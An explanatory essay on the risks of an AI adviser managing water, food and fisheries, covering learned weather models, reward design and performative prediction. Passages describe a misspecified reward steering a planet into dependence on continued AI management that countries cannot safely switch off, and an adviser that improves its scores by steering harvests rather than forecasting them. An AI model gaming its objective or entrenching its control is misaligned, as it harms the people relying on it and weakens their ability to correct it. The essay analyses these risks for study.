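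The same researchers found a drawback to speed. In thousands of simulations of a power grid, they gave AI to more and more of its operators. At some point the whole grid began to perform worse, because the operators without AI could not make sense of the unexpected moves of those who had it. Giving every operator the same system would remove this mismatch, but all the operators would then share the same blind spots.

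Coordination is another argument for delegation, since rivers, weather and markets cross borders but most ministries work within them. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, describes how warmer seas favour jellyfish, which clog the cooling intakes of coastal power stations and force the stations to shut down. A fisheries department might notice the jellyfish and a grid operator might notice the shutdown, but neither is responsible for the whole chain. A system with data from both could in principle predict the problem.

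Countries already cooperate on learned forecasts. ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* describes a project with 17 national weather services, which share data, standards and computing time, with the work spread across many countries. The project shows that governments can develop a learned model of the Earth together without handing any decision to it. But agreeing on a forecast is much easier than agreeing on how to divide water, because every country wants the forecast to be right.

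The remaining argument is that people have managed the planet badly. Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025), in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, note that ocean heat reached a record in 2024 and that humanity has crossed several planetary boundaries, the estimated limits within which the Earth stays stable enough for people to prosper. After a two-day workshop and a review of more than 8,500 publications, they conclude that responsible uses of AI in sustainability research are "an urgent necessity". Google DeepMind paid for the workshop and some of the other work, and employs two of the authors. Galaz and colleagues nonetheless take AI's drawbacks seriously, including bias, unequal access and its use of water and energy.

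Galaz and colleagues, however, conclude that AI should help scientists find patterns and improve decisions that people then make. The case for the adviser also assumes that people will go on deciding badly however good their information is. There is some support for this in Europe, where ministers set catch limits above the scientific advice they had been given. A better estimate of the fish stock would not necessarily have changed their minds. If the problem is that politicians give in to pressure, only a system with real authority would help, and this is a much better argument for delegation than the accuracy of any forecast.

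But giving the system authority would not remove the disagreement behind the pressure. A minister who allows a larger catch may be ignoring the science, or she may accept it and still choose to keep a fishing town in work for another year. Someone would have to tell the system how much the town's jobs are worth compared with next year's fish. A central bank is a partial precedent, since politicians give it a goal and then leave it alone, but its officials can explain their decisions and a parliament can question them.

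Pérez-Ortiz wants researchers to direct AI towards planetary goals, but she doubts that present methods suit these problems. She distinguishes "wicked" problems from tame ones, such as turning a wind farm's turbines to catch the most wind, which have a clear objective and a measurable result. In a wicked problem, people disagree about the objective and each intervention changes the system. Adapting a region to climate change is one example, and it offers no safe way to learn by trial and error.

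She illustrates the danger with self-driving electric cars. Automation cuts a car's operating emissions by 21% on average. But people travel more when travel is easier, and once manufacturing and new infrastructure are included, the cars may emit about 8% more greenhouse gas than ordinary electric ones. Similarly, if the adviser made reservoirs run dry less often, farmers might plant crops that use more water, and after ten good years the region would need more water than it did at the start.

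People would not necessarily do better, since ministries also pursue narrow targets and overlook side effects. A fair test would compare the adviser with ministries as they are, including those that ignore their own scientists. The adviser might well do better for many years, and each good year would make it harder to justify paying for a second opinion.

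## How does a machine form its own model of the Earth, and where does that model break?

The adviser would need to predict the effects of opening a gate or selling a grain reserve. Weather forecasting is a good example of how a machine might learn to do this from data. Learned weather models are already in use, and because their forecasts can be checked against the actual weather every day, researchers have been able to look hard for conditions in which the models fail.

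### Equations and fitted functions

A physical weather model uses equations that describe how air moves and how it gains and loses heat. A computer divides the atmosphere into boxes, calculates how fast wind, temperature and pressure are changing in each box, and uses these rates to work out the values a few minutes later. It then repeats the calculation from the new values. At ten minutes per step, a ten-day forecast takes 1,440 steps. Many clouds are smaller than a box, so scientists add rules that approximate their effects.

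A learned model skips the rates of change. It takes the state of the atmosphere at time t, which is a long list of numbers called x(t), and puts it through a neural network f with parameters θ. The output is the state several hours later:

x(t + Δt) ≈ f_θ(x(t))

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models all work in broadly this way, usually with a time step Δt of 6 to 24 hours. To forecast further ahead, the computer feeds each output back in as the next input. With six-hour steps, it applies the same function forty times for a ten-day forecast. FourCastNet, one of the earlier models, uses 20 variables on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart, so each state contains about 20 million numbers.

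Training looks for the parameters that make the following quantity as small as possible:

error(θ) = average over all times t of ‖f_θ(x(t)) − x(t + Δt)‖²

The bars and the square mean that the program takes the difference between forecast and record at every grid point, squares it and adds up the results. Some models use plain differences instead of squares. Models that produce a range of forecasts use a score that also accounts for the range.

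Nothing in this formula refers to air, energy or gravity, or to which errors matter to people. A calm afternoon over the Pacific counts as much as a hurricane of the same size over a city, and there are far more calm afternoons. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. A model could therefore forecast cyclones rather badly with little effect on its average error.

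Once trained, AI weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the leading physical models, according to *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). A forecaster can therefore run many more forecasts from slightly different starting points.

### The record behind the training

Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, so there is no full record of, for example, the wind measured at every grid point four times a day since 1979. Most learned weather models therefore train on a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather, usually ERA5 from ECMWF. ECMWF produces it by running a physical weather model through past decades and repeatedly adjusting the model's state to fit observations made within a few hours of each moment. The result is a complete map of the atmosphere at every time step,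 including places where nobody was measuring.

Learned weather models get much of their knowledge, and some of their faults, from physical models. The physical model behind ERA5 works on a grid of about 31 kilometres, which is coarse compared with the core of a cyclone, and ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. A network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would underestimate them too.

The adviser would need a similar record of harvests, grain stocks and water use. If district officials stopped sending reports during a famine, somebody would have to estimate the missing figures, making the record least reliable for the years that mattered most. The adviser would learn from those estimates as if they were measurements.

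### Accurate forecasts without the familiar physics

A learned weather model's inputs and outputs are named quantities, such as temperature or pressure, but the numbers it computes in between have no names and may not match any familiar idea. Anyone can still check whether the forecasts obey known physical laws.

Sun and his co-authors did this with cyclones. Well above the ground, the pressure difference that pushes air towards a cyclone's centre roughly balances the effects of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

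g × (slope of Z) = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, and its slope is how quickly it rises with distance r from the centre. V is the wind speed around the centre, g is gravity, and f depends on latitude. The cyclones in ERA5 satisfy this balance, but those in FourCastNet's forecasts violate it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the model forecasts the storm's strength fairly well.

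Learned models reproduce other physical relationships better. In strong cyclones, high winds go with low central pressure. On a scale where −1 means that the two always move in opposite directions, Chalumeau and colleagues measured −0.88 in ECMWF's own analysis of the weather, and −0.83 and −0.84 in two newer learned models. One of these, FGN, was trained on a score that treats each variable at each place separately, so its training did not require wind and pressure to agree. A learned model can evidently learn one physical relationship and miss another, and the only way to find out which it has learned is to test each one.

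Hassanzadeh's group trained networks to run forecasting in reverse, working out yesterday's weather from today's. This is hard to do with physical equations because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, and running these processes backward magnifies every small error until the calculation fails. But a learned model stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. The learned models also lacked the butterfly effect. In a physical model, tiny differences in the starting state grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but in the learned models they grew slowly.

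Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both these oddities and the accuracy of the forecasts to a single cause. The training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions of the air, so a network learns their overall effect on large-scale weather but not the rapid growth of errors they cause. To test this, they ran several official versions of Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei. The version with 24-hour steps produced useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps, which include more of the fast motions, behaved more like a physical model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

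In these tests, the less physical model gave the better forecasts. So a run of accurate forecasts would not show that the adviser represents a river as a hydrologist does. And if hydrologists found something physically absurd in the adviser, that alone would not show that this week's advice was bad.

### A program that manages a small planet

To choose actions as well as make forecasts, a system needs a set of possible actions and a way of scoring their results. Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*. They used two very simplified World-Earth models, which combine natural processes, such as the build-up of carbon in the air, with human ones, such as economic growth. They wanted the program to discover policies that people could then study, not to take charge itself.

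Three numbers describe the state of the smaller planet. A is the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level, Y is the world's yearly economic output, and S is the stock of knowledge about renewable energy. They change as follows:

- change in A per year = emissions − A/50
- change in Y per year = (0.03 − damage × A) × Y
- change in S per year = renewable energy produced − S/50

In the model, nature gradually absorbs carbon, the economy grows by 3% a year minus climate damage, and people learn about renewable energy by using it and forget what they learned if they stop. A state is acceptable if excess carbon is below 345 billion tonnes and output is at least 40 trillion dollars a year.

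At each step, the program has four options. It can do nothing, support an energy transition through carbon taxes or subsidies, halve the basic growth rate to 1.5%, or do the last two together.

The program has no access to the equations. It learns by trying options and estimating a value Q for each option in each state:

Q(state, option) = reward now + 0.96 × best Q in the next state

The program chooses at random at first and stores what happens. Training then adjusts a small neural network until the two sides of the formula roughly agree. After that, the program can pick the option with the highest value. Training took up to 10,000 simulated runs, and each experiment took an hour or two on an ordinary laptop.

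The factor of 0.96 applies at every step, so a reward 50 steps ahead is worth only about 13% as much as the same reward now. Strnad's team treated this factor as one of several technical settings to adjust until the program learned well, which is reasonable in an experiment. But in the adviser, the same number would determine how much a harvest thirty years from now counts relative to this year's, and a minister might never learn that an engineer had chosen it.

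### Two rewards, two futures

The study compared two rewards. The survival reward gave one point for each step in which the planet was within both limits and nothing otherwise. The boundary distance reward gave more points the further the planet was from the limits, measured in units of its present distance from them.

With the distance reward, the program always reached the same future after enough training, one in which excess carbon disappeared while renewable knowledge and economic output grew without limit. Once the planet was well along this path, the program could stop intervening without anything going wrong.

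With the survival reward, the program sometimes found that future too. At other times it steered towards a fossil-fuel economy that had lost its knowledge of renewables and lay just inside the limits. The planet could stay there indefinitely, but only if the program kept intervening, and the planet could no longer return to the safe region.

Both futures earn the same survival reward, one point at every step, but someone who asked a program to keep the world within its limits would surely prefer the first. A reward is misspecified when a policy can score highly on it without doing what its designers wanted. Wiener's bottle factory had this fault, and the adviser could easily have it too. If its reward depended only on how many days reservoirs ran dry, it could score highly by never releasing any water.

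The fossil-fuel future is particularly worrying for the threat model because it makes the planet depend on continued management. An adviser with a reward like this could leave fifteen countries unable to switch it off safely. This could happen even if the adviser did not aim to stay switched on, because its reward is no higher if the countries can manage without it.

The distance reward did better, but it measures distance by putting tonnes of carbon and dollars on one scale, so different units could favour a different path. It also keeps rising with output, however rich the planet already is. Neither reward accounts for how the output is shared, because neither model records who gets it.

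The program found acceptable paths that an earlier study, which divided the possible states into small blocks, had judged impossible. Starting from today's conditions, a path had to combine the energy transition with slower growth, then drop the restraint on growth before output fell too low. Near the limits, the program switched the energy policy rapidly on and off, which had roughly the same effect as a smaller permanent tax. A parliament could not change policy that quickly, and Strnad and colleagues suggest letting the program choose among several tax levels instead.

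The larger planet had seven variables, including population, temperature and the carbon stored on land. The successful policy protected nature throughout, subsidised renewables most of the time and delayed the carbon tax, because an immediate tax would have pushed consumption below the minimum. After some training, the program still often did nothing between years 20 and 60, and the planet stayed within the limits for decades before crossing the carbon limit some time after year 100. The program started to act early enough only after many more runs, which were possible only because the centuries were simulated.

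The learning system eventually did about as well with only population, capital and renewable knowledge as it did with all seven variables. Random measurement errors were a bigger problem than missing variables, and in the larger model they could drastically reduce its success. The adviser would have to work with river gauge readings and harvest reports that contain many such errors.

Later work, such as Chapman and colleagues' proposals for rivers and harvests, has brought the idea closer to real management. Pérez-Ortiz's doubts about wicked problems apply here too, since the choice of objective strongly influenced the outcome even on a model planet with three variables.

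These experiments understate the adviser's risks, because people wrote the equations of both planets and the program learned only the policy. The adviser would also learn its model of the Earth, and errors in that model could make its policy worse. Suppose the model overestimates how quickly an aquifer refills after heavy pumping, because the record contains few cases of it. Policies of heavy pumping will then score best in the simulation, so training will favour them. The search for a high score can therefore lead to the conditions about which the model has the least data.

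Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system trained on and those it now meets. The adviser's own advice could cause such a shift, as with the aquifer, and a warming climate would cause others regardless of the advice.

### Weather that breaks records

The most thorough test of learned weather models under such conditions is *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, *Science Advances*, April 2026). It compares ECMWF's physical model HRES with three learned models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather, and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai. It also covers versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that run on the data available to working forecasters.

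A record here is a value more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, the period on which almost all of the learned models were trained. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land outside Antarctica. These totals count each grid point and time separately, so one large heatwave adds many records.

Across all the weather of 2020, every learned model beat HRES on wind speed at nearly every forecast range, and all except Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most ranges. But on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat every learned model at almost every range. The gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead and narrowed beyond five days.

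The learned models also consistently forecast heat records that were too cool, cold records that were too warm and wind records that were too weak. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if each forecast had a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data for that place. HRES had a much smaller bias, and its error for cold records hardly grew with the margin. The learned models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about the right number.

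A model that forecast disaster every day would score very well if it were tested only on extremes that happened. Zhang and colleagues therefore also selected cases by what the models had forecast, and counted false alarms as well as misses. HRES still performed best. It also performed best in 2018, a year with a different pattern of Pacific Ocean temperatures.

They also found that the learned models tended to go wrong on the same events, even though they came from different organisations, and suggest that the shared training data may be responsible. If fifteen countries bought advisers from several suppliers to spread the risk, they might therefore get less protection than they expected.

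The study left out rain because ERA5's rainfall figures are less reliable. This limits its use for decisions about water and food, since rain fills reservoirs. Results are also less uniform in case studies. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues report that learned models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well, but did worse than HRES on that summer's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. GraphCast also forecast the extraordinary rain in Dubai in 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred in other regions.

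An error towards the familiar is especially bad in a warning system because, as KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) points out, a warning can then come too late or not at all. If the adviser's river forecasts had a similar limit, the adviser would keep reservoirs too full before a record flood and release too much water before a record drought. Nobody has shown that its forecasts have this limit, but the countries would want to know before relying on it.

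### Removing the strongest cyclones

Zhang's comparison cannot fully separate the effect of missing examples from the other differences between the two kinds of model. To isolate that effect, Sun and colleagues used a single learned model, FourCastNet, in their 2025 study and changed only its training data.

A tropical cyclone is stronger when the pressure at its centre is lower. Researchers trained one version of the weather model FourCastNet on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For another, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. This took out a quarter of the data, so they also trained a control version without a random quarter of the data but with all the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, then tested it on 20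 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5.

The complete version and the control both forecast these storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones failed. Its storms began to intensify, but the intensification slowed near the limit of its training data, and their pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When the forecast started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

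In September 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour within 24 hours. Nearly all of the 255 forecasts from the complete version and the control reached Category 5 strength. Every forecast from the reduced version showed the hurricane weakening at first, and none showed its pressure falling below 980 hectopascals in five days. An official who relied on the reduced version would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

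The usual scores did not reveal the problem, because the reduced version was about as accurate as the others for ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strongest cyclones. A ministry that used such a model and checked its average accuracy every month would have missed the problem.

The network had encountered such low pressure in training, because storms outside the tropics often reach it and plenty of them remained in the data. Those storms did not help, probably because they work differently from tropical cyclones. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from rising moist air, and its strongest winds circle close to the centre. Storms outside the tropics draw theirs from temperature contrasts and can have low pressure with quite gentle winds.

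In a more encouraging test, the team removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. Tested on Category 5 storms from the basin whose strong cyclones had been removed, both versions forecast that every storm would intensify, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, the version trained without that basin's strong cyclones did about as well as the one trained on the complete data. So the network could apply what it had learned from storms in one ocean to another, provided the storms worked in the same way.

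The adviser might similarly learn from a drought in Spain how to handle its first severe drought in Morocco, if the two have the same causes. That makes data from many countries valuable and is a reasonable argument for a shared system. Data from other regions would not help with a change that is new everywhere.

AI weather models can have trouble with storms that behave unusually as well as with unusually strong ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined storms from 2020 to 2024 and found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physical models overall, but worse for the few storms that suddenly changed direction, such as Khanun in 2023.

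### Newer models and other repairs

*Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University, who calls the three models in Zhang's study an older generation. Each produces a single forecast, which tends towards the average of the possible outcomes and so smooths out extremes. Newer models produce many forecasts and should cover unlikely outcomes better.

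The newer models are better at some things. Chalumeau and co-authors tested three of them on 178 cyclones against ECMWF's physical system, which also produces many forecasts. Of the 41 storms from 2025 whose tracks they could compare, FGN forecast the location better for about 90%. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately, but its peak winds were still too weak several days ahead, while the physical system's stayed within 10% of the reference on average. In TCBench, another benchmark the team discusses, a physical system beat the learned ones even on tracks, though the models and storms were different.

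This shows progress on severe storms, but the test did not single out storms beyond the newer models' training record, so it does not show whether the models can forecast them. Zhang's team expects similar trouble with such storms because the newer models learned from the same historical data. In May, the team was still testing these models.

Another remedy is to add simulated extremes to the training data. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) describes a way to make them. The method starts from a real hurricane and searches for small changes to the initial weather that would have made it far worse. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered version, it turns west towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its pressure falls more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. The method gave similar results for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

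Sun's experiment is evidence that training on strong storms helps, since the versions that had such examples did much better. But those storms came from the historical record, and the network could learn something false from simulated storms if the simulation is wrong, so Sun's team prefers to make them with physical models. The team doubts that a learned model could generate them, because nobody has yet shown that such models can produce realistic extremes beyond their training data. Someone must also think of the right disaster to simulate, which is easier for hurricanes than for a breakdown of grain markets.

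Hybrid models combine physical equations with learned parts. Sebastian Engelke, who worked on Zhang's study, calls them the "best of both worlds" because the equations still apply in conditions that nobody has recorded. This is plausible, but Sun's team wrote in 2025 that it should not be assumed before testing hybrids such as NeuralGCM on unprecedented storms. The team was also cautious about forcing a network to obey a physical law. The complete version of FourCastNet violated the wind balance about as badly as the reduced version but forecast the strong storms much better, so the reduced version seems to have suffered more from the missing examples than from violating that balance.

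For now, Zhang's team recommends running physical and learned models side by side, as ECMWF does. This approach has the best support because each kind of model makes up for the other's weaknesses. It also costs more, and it works only while there are people who can maintain the physical model and decide which model to believe when the two disagree. Doing the same for a river basin would require a physical model that covers rivers, harvests and grain prices together, and nobody has one nearly as reliable as HRES.

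### From days to decades

These results concern the weather a few days ahead, so they don't show that a learned system would manage water or food badly over decades. A resource plan depends much more on how often droughts come than on the date of the next one, and a model can get individual storms wrong but still be right about their frequency. Slow decisions also leave some time for correction, since a country that is storing too little grain may notice after two poor harvests.

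People have the same bias. Zhang's team notes that societies prepare mainly for the kinds of disaster they have seen in recent decades, and that the damage tends to be especially large when an event goes well beyond them. A ministry that sizes its reserves by the worst drought its officials can remember also has a soft ceiling on what it plans for, but its hydrologists can at least argue from the physics of the river that a worse drought is possible.

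But the problem could become more serious over decades. The climate moves further from the training record every year, so conditions that are rare exceptions in a test on 2020 could become ordinary. Sun's team raises a related concern about learned climate models, which can generate thousands of years of artificial weather with little computation. Planners would like to use this weather to estimate how often the worst droughts and storms occur. But if the training record covers only forty years, the simulations may contain no reliable information about anything rarer or stronger. The team presents this as speculation that needs careful study.

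A network also has much less data to learn from over long periods. Between 1979 and 2017, ERA5 provides about 57,000 six-hour steps to train on, but only three complete, non-overlapping decades. Data on policies is scarcer still, because each country has followed only one policy at a time and there is no record of what the alternatives would have done. A network learning to allocate water over thirty years would have to train mostly in simulations, so it would depend on the simulator and the reward being right.

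The same shortage makes the advice hard to check. ECMWF could check its learned model against each day's weather before putting it into service. The fifteen countries could test the adviser's weekly forecasts the same way, but they would have to wait thirty years to judge its thirty-year plan for an aquifer, and by then the adviser would have updated itself more than 1,500 times.

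## What does learning while in service add to the danger?

One reason to keep updating the adviser every week for thirty years is that a model goes out of date once it stops learning. If engineers had frozen the adviser in 2025, its advice in 2045 would still reflect the rainfall, crops and dams of twenty years earlier. The American duck-hunting model, which leaves out climate change, already has a mild version of this problem. Chapman and colleagues distinguish a system that has entered a new state, such as a river in drought, from one whose rules have changed, so that the same rain no longer produces the same flow. A frozen model may cope with an ordinary drought, but once the rules change, advice based on what it learned earlier starts to go wrong.

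There is good reason to let the adviser learn. But it might lose old abilities as it gained new ones, and it would be learning from a world its own advice had changed.

### Ways to keep a model current

Engineers can keep a system current in several ways, some of which are much easier to check than others.

- Scheduled retraining. Engineers train a new version on recent data, test it and then replace the old one, as ECMWF does with AIFS.
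- Updating from each observation. The program adjusts the parameters slightly whenever a new measurement arrives, so no version lasts long enough to test.
- Stored memory. The parameters stay fixed, but the system saves records of past cases and consults them later. Its answers can change even though the parameters are identical.

The adviser's Sunday update is scheduled retraining with very little time between versions. A stored memory would be the easiest change to undo, since engineers could delete a bad record. To remove a bad lesson spread over billions of parameters, they would have to restore an earlier version, losing whatever else the adviser had learned since.

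In 2026, the companies that make the largest AI models still mostly train a model, release it and later replace it. Letting a large network keep learning while in use remains a research problem, mainly because of forgetting. The basic update formula does not protect what the network learned before, so if the adviser learns from ten wet years in a row, it may lose much of what it knew about drought. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s. The adviser's weekly scores would not reveal the loss during the wet years, so somebody would have to keep testing it on old droughts.

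The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples with new ones. Other methods limit changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, or add new parameters and leave the old ones alone. These methods reduce forgetting, but they take extra computing time or make the network slower to learn. A changing climate also makes it harder to decide what to preserve. Records of a 1990s drought may be among the adviser's few examples of severe drought, but they may also describe a river fed by a glacier that has since shrunk.

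### When advice changes the data

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, change the outcome because people act on them. He concluded that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, three economists replied in 1954 that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. At least one forecast then equals the outcome it causes.

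Machine learning researchers mostly ignored this problem until Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues included it in the mathematics of training in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (2022), Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter point out that the usual test of a model, on data held back from training, assumes that conditions in use will match those in training. Using the adviser would violate this assumption because its advice would change those conditions.

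In ordinary training, the data come from a fixed source. In performative prediction, they come from D(θ), the distribution of data that arises when people use a model with parameters θ. The error that matters after release is therefore

real error of θ = average error of model θ on data from D(θ)

Changing θ now changes both the model and the data it will have to handle. Engineers who notice that the data have shifted will usually retrain the model, which shifts the data again.

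A model is at a stable point if retraining would leave it as it is:

θ_S = the θ with the smallest average error on data from D(θ_S)

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated full retraining settles at a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the parameters change, β measures how strongly a shift in the data affects the slope that training follows, and γ measures how steeply the error rises on either side of its lowest point. Roughly, retraining settles if the world reacts weakly to the model and the best model is clearly better than its neighbours. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size.

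Updating in small steps also converges, but the proof requires the world to react even more weakly. If β and γ are both 1, full retraining is guaranteed to converge for any ε below 1. The guarantee for small steps holds only for ε below one half, and this limit is lower for larger steps.

When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Something similar could happen with grain. If the adviser forecasts a wheat shortage, farmers in fifteen countries might plant wheat and create a glut. After learning from the glut, the adviser would recommend other crops, which would cause a wheat shortage.

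Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that retraining on data kept from earlier rounds converges for more problems and, in experiments, converges faster. The original proof also requires the model's error, plotted against its parameters, to curve upward everywhere like a bowl, and a neural network's error does not. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore describes the world as reacting to a model's predictions and not directly to its parameters, which is also closer to what happens on a farm.

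### Stable and still wrong

At a stable point, no other model does better on the data that arise under the current one. A different model might still have brought about a world in which its own error was much smaller. This is easy to miss because the adviser appears to be succeeding: its updates get smaller every week, its forecasts match the incoming data, and further training changes nothing.

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case in which retraining leads to the worst model available. The model has one parameter, θ, and the data consist of a single number, z, which depends on θ. With convenient values for their constants, z settles at 0.75θ and the error is θ²/2 − θz, which can be negative and is better when lower.

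| Release | θ | Error on the data used for training | Error on the data that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | not applicable | −0.250 |
| First retraining | 0.75 | −0.281 | −0.141 |
| Second retraining | 0.56 | −0.158 | −0.079 |
| Third retraining | 0.42 | −0.089 | −0.044 |

An engineer who looked only at the training scores would see an improvement every time, because each retraining lowers the error on the data in hand. The first retraining lowers it from −0.250 to −0.281. But using the new model changes the data, and the error rises to −0.141, worse than before retraining. As retraining continues, the parameter approaches zero, where retraining no longer changes it and the real error is as high as it can be.

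This case is artificial. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, stable points lie close to the best model, and the gap shrinks as the feedback weakens. If the adviser's recommendations barely affected rivers and markets, retraining would do little harm. But advice on dams, grain reserves and planting in fifteen countries is meant to have a large effect, and Miller and colleagues show that the proven limit on the gap can then become too loose to be useful.

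It is also hard to tell whether a stable model is a good one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking whether a model is stable requires only the data that arise under that model, but showing that it is the best one requires knowing what would have happened under all the others. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data that arise under it never contradict it.

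They also distinguish two ways in which a new model can achieve a small error. It can fit present conditions well, or it can steer the world into conditions that are easier to predict. If the present data come from a model φ, the error of a new model θ after release has two parts:

real error of θ = error of θ on D(φ) + (error of θ on D(θ) − error of θ on D(φ))

The term before the plus sign measures learning, and the part in brackets measures steering. Suppose the adviser's score depends on how accurately it forecasts harvests. If it recommends the same hardy, low-yielding crop everywhere, harvests will vary less and its forecasts will improve, though people will have less to eat. Engineers who keep whichever version scores best after release may select for this behavior, even if the adviser has no plan to do it.

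The basic theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. This is a poor description of an aquifer or a fish stock, because if a bad model has already emptied the aquifer, going back to last year's parameters will not refill it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension in which the effects of past models persist, which is much closer to the adviser's situation.

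### An invented fishery

The following fishery is an illustration with deliberately simple numbers. A system sets a yearly quota from the catch rate, which is how much the boats catch per day at sea. It assumes that the catch rate rises and falls in proportion to the stock. But skippers look for the places where fish are still dense, so the catch rate falls much more slowly than the stock:

catch index = 100 × (stock/100)^0.3

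The quota is 20% of the stock that the index implies. When the stock is 100, the index is 100 and the quota is 20. If the stock falls to 50, the index is about 81 and the quota is about 16, nearly a third of the remaining fish. If the stock falls to 10, the index is about 50 and the quota is about 10, which is the whole stock.

Suppose also that the fish left after each season grow and breed enough to increase the stock by a quarter. A quota of 20% of the true stock would then keep it level. After a bad spawning year has cut the stock to 50, the system's quotas have this effect:

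| Year | True stock | Stock the index implies | Quota | Share of the true stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 81 | 16 | 32% |
| 2 | 42 | 77 | 15 | 37% |
| 3 | 33 | 72 | 14 | 43% |
| 4 | 24 | 65 | 13 | 55% |
| 5 | 14 | 55 | 11 | 81% |
| 6 | 3 | 36 | 7 | more than all of it |

The boats take a growing share of the stock, even though the quota falls every year and so looks cautious. With an accurate count, the quota in year 1 would have been 10 and the stock would have stayed at 50.

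Retraining every year might not save this fishery. In year 1, the system forecasts that the index will stay at 81, but in year 2 the index is 77. The system can account for the difference by slightly lowering its estimate of how fast the fish breed, or slightly raising its estimate of how many die. It then forecasts 73 for year 3 and observes 72, so the update seems to have worked, but the true stock that year is 33. A careful system would also cut its quota from 20% to about 16% to reflect the lower breeding estimate. But 16% of the estimated 77 in year 2 is about 12, which is still well over a quarter of the actual stock of 42.

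The system needs a fish count that does not depend on where crews choose to fish, because better catch data of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

### Canada's northern cod

The northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported the largest cod fishery in the world. *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, by Schijns, Froese and colleagues, describes how the stock sustained fishing for about 500 years, then collapsed within a few decades under management that seemed sophisticated. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, after the collapse.

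Government scientists estimated the northern cod stock with equations they had written themselves, using both commercial catch rates and research surveys. Walters and Maguire (1996) concluded in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse* that relying on commercial catch rates creates a serious risk of overestimating a stock, and that governments need to keep paying for independent surveys.

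Research tows help show why catch rates can mislead. According to *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, the share of survey tows that brought up less than 100 kilograms of cod rose from 76% in 1981 to 97% in 1992. The share with medium catches fell from 22% to 2%. But the share that brought up more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5% until 1992, when it fell to zero. Cod were disappearing from most of the sea while a few patches remained as dense as ever, so a skipper who could find those patches had little reason to think anything was wrong.

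Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod*, offer a different explanation, that the cod moved south in the early 1990s and crowded together there. They report densities in the south four times those of the 1980s, alongside declines in the north. The tow study found no such shift. If Rose and colleagues are right, independent surveys are also a less reliable remedy, because even surveys independent of the fleet can mislead people who look at only part of the range. In the south, acoustic and trawl survey results rose along with the catch rates.

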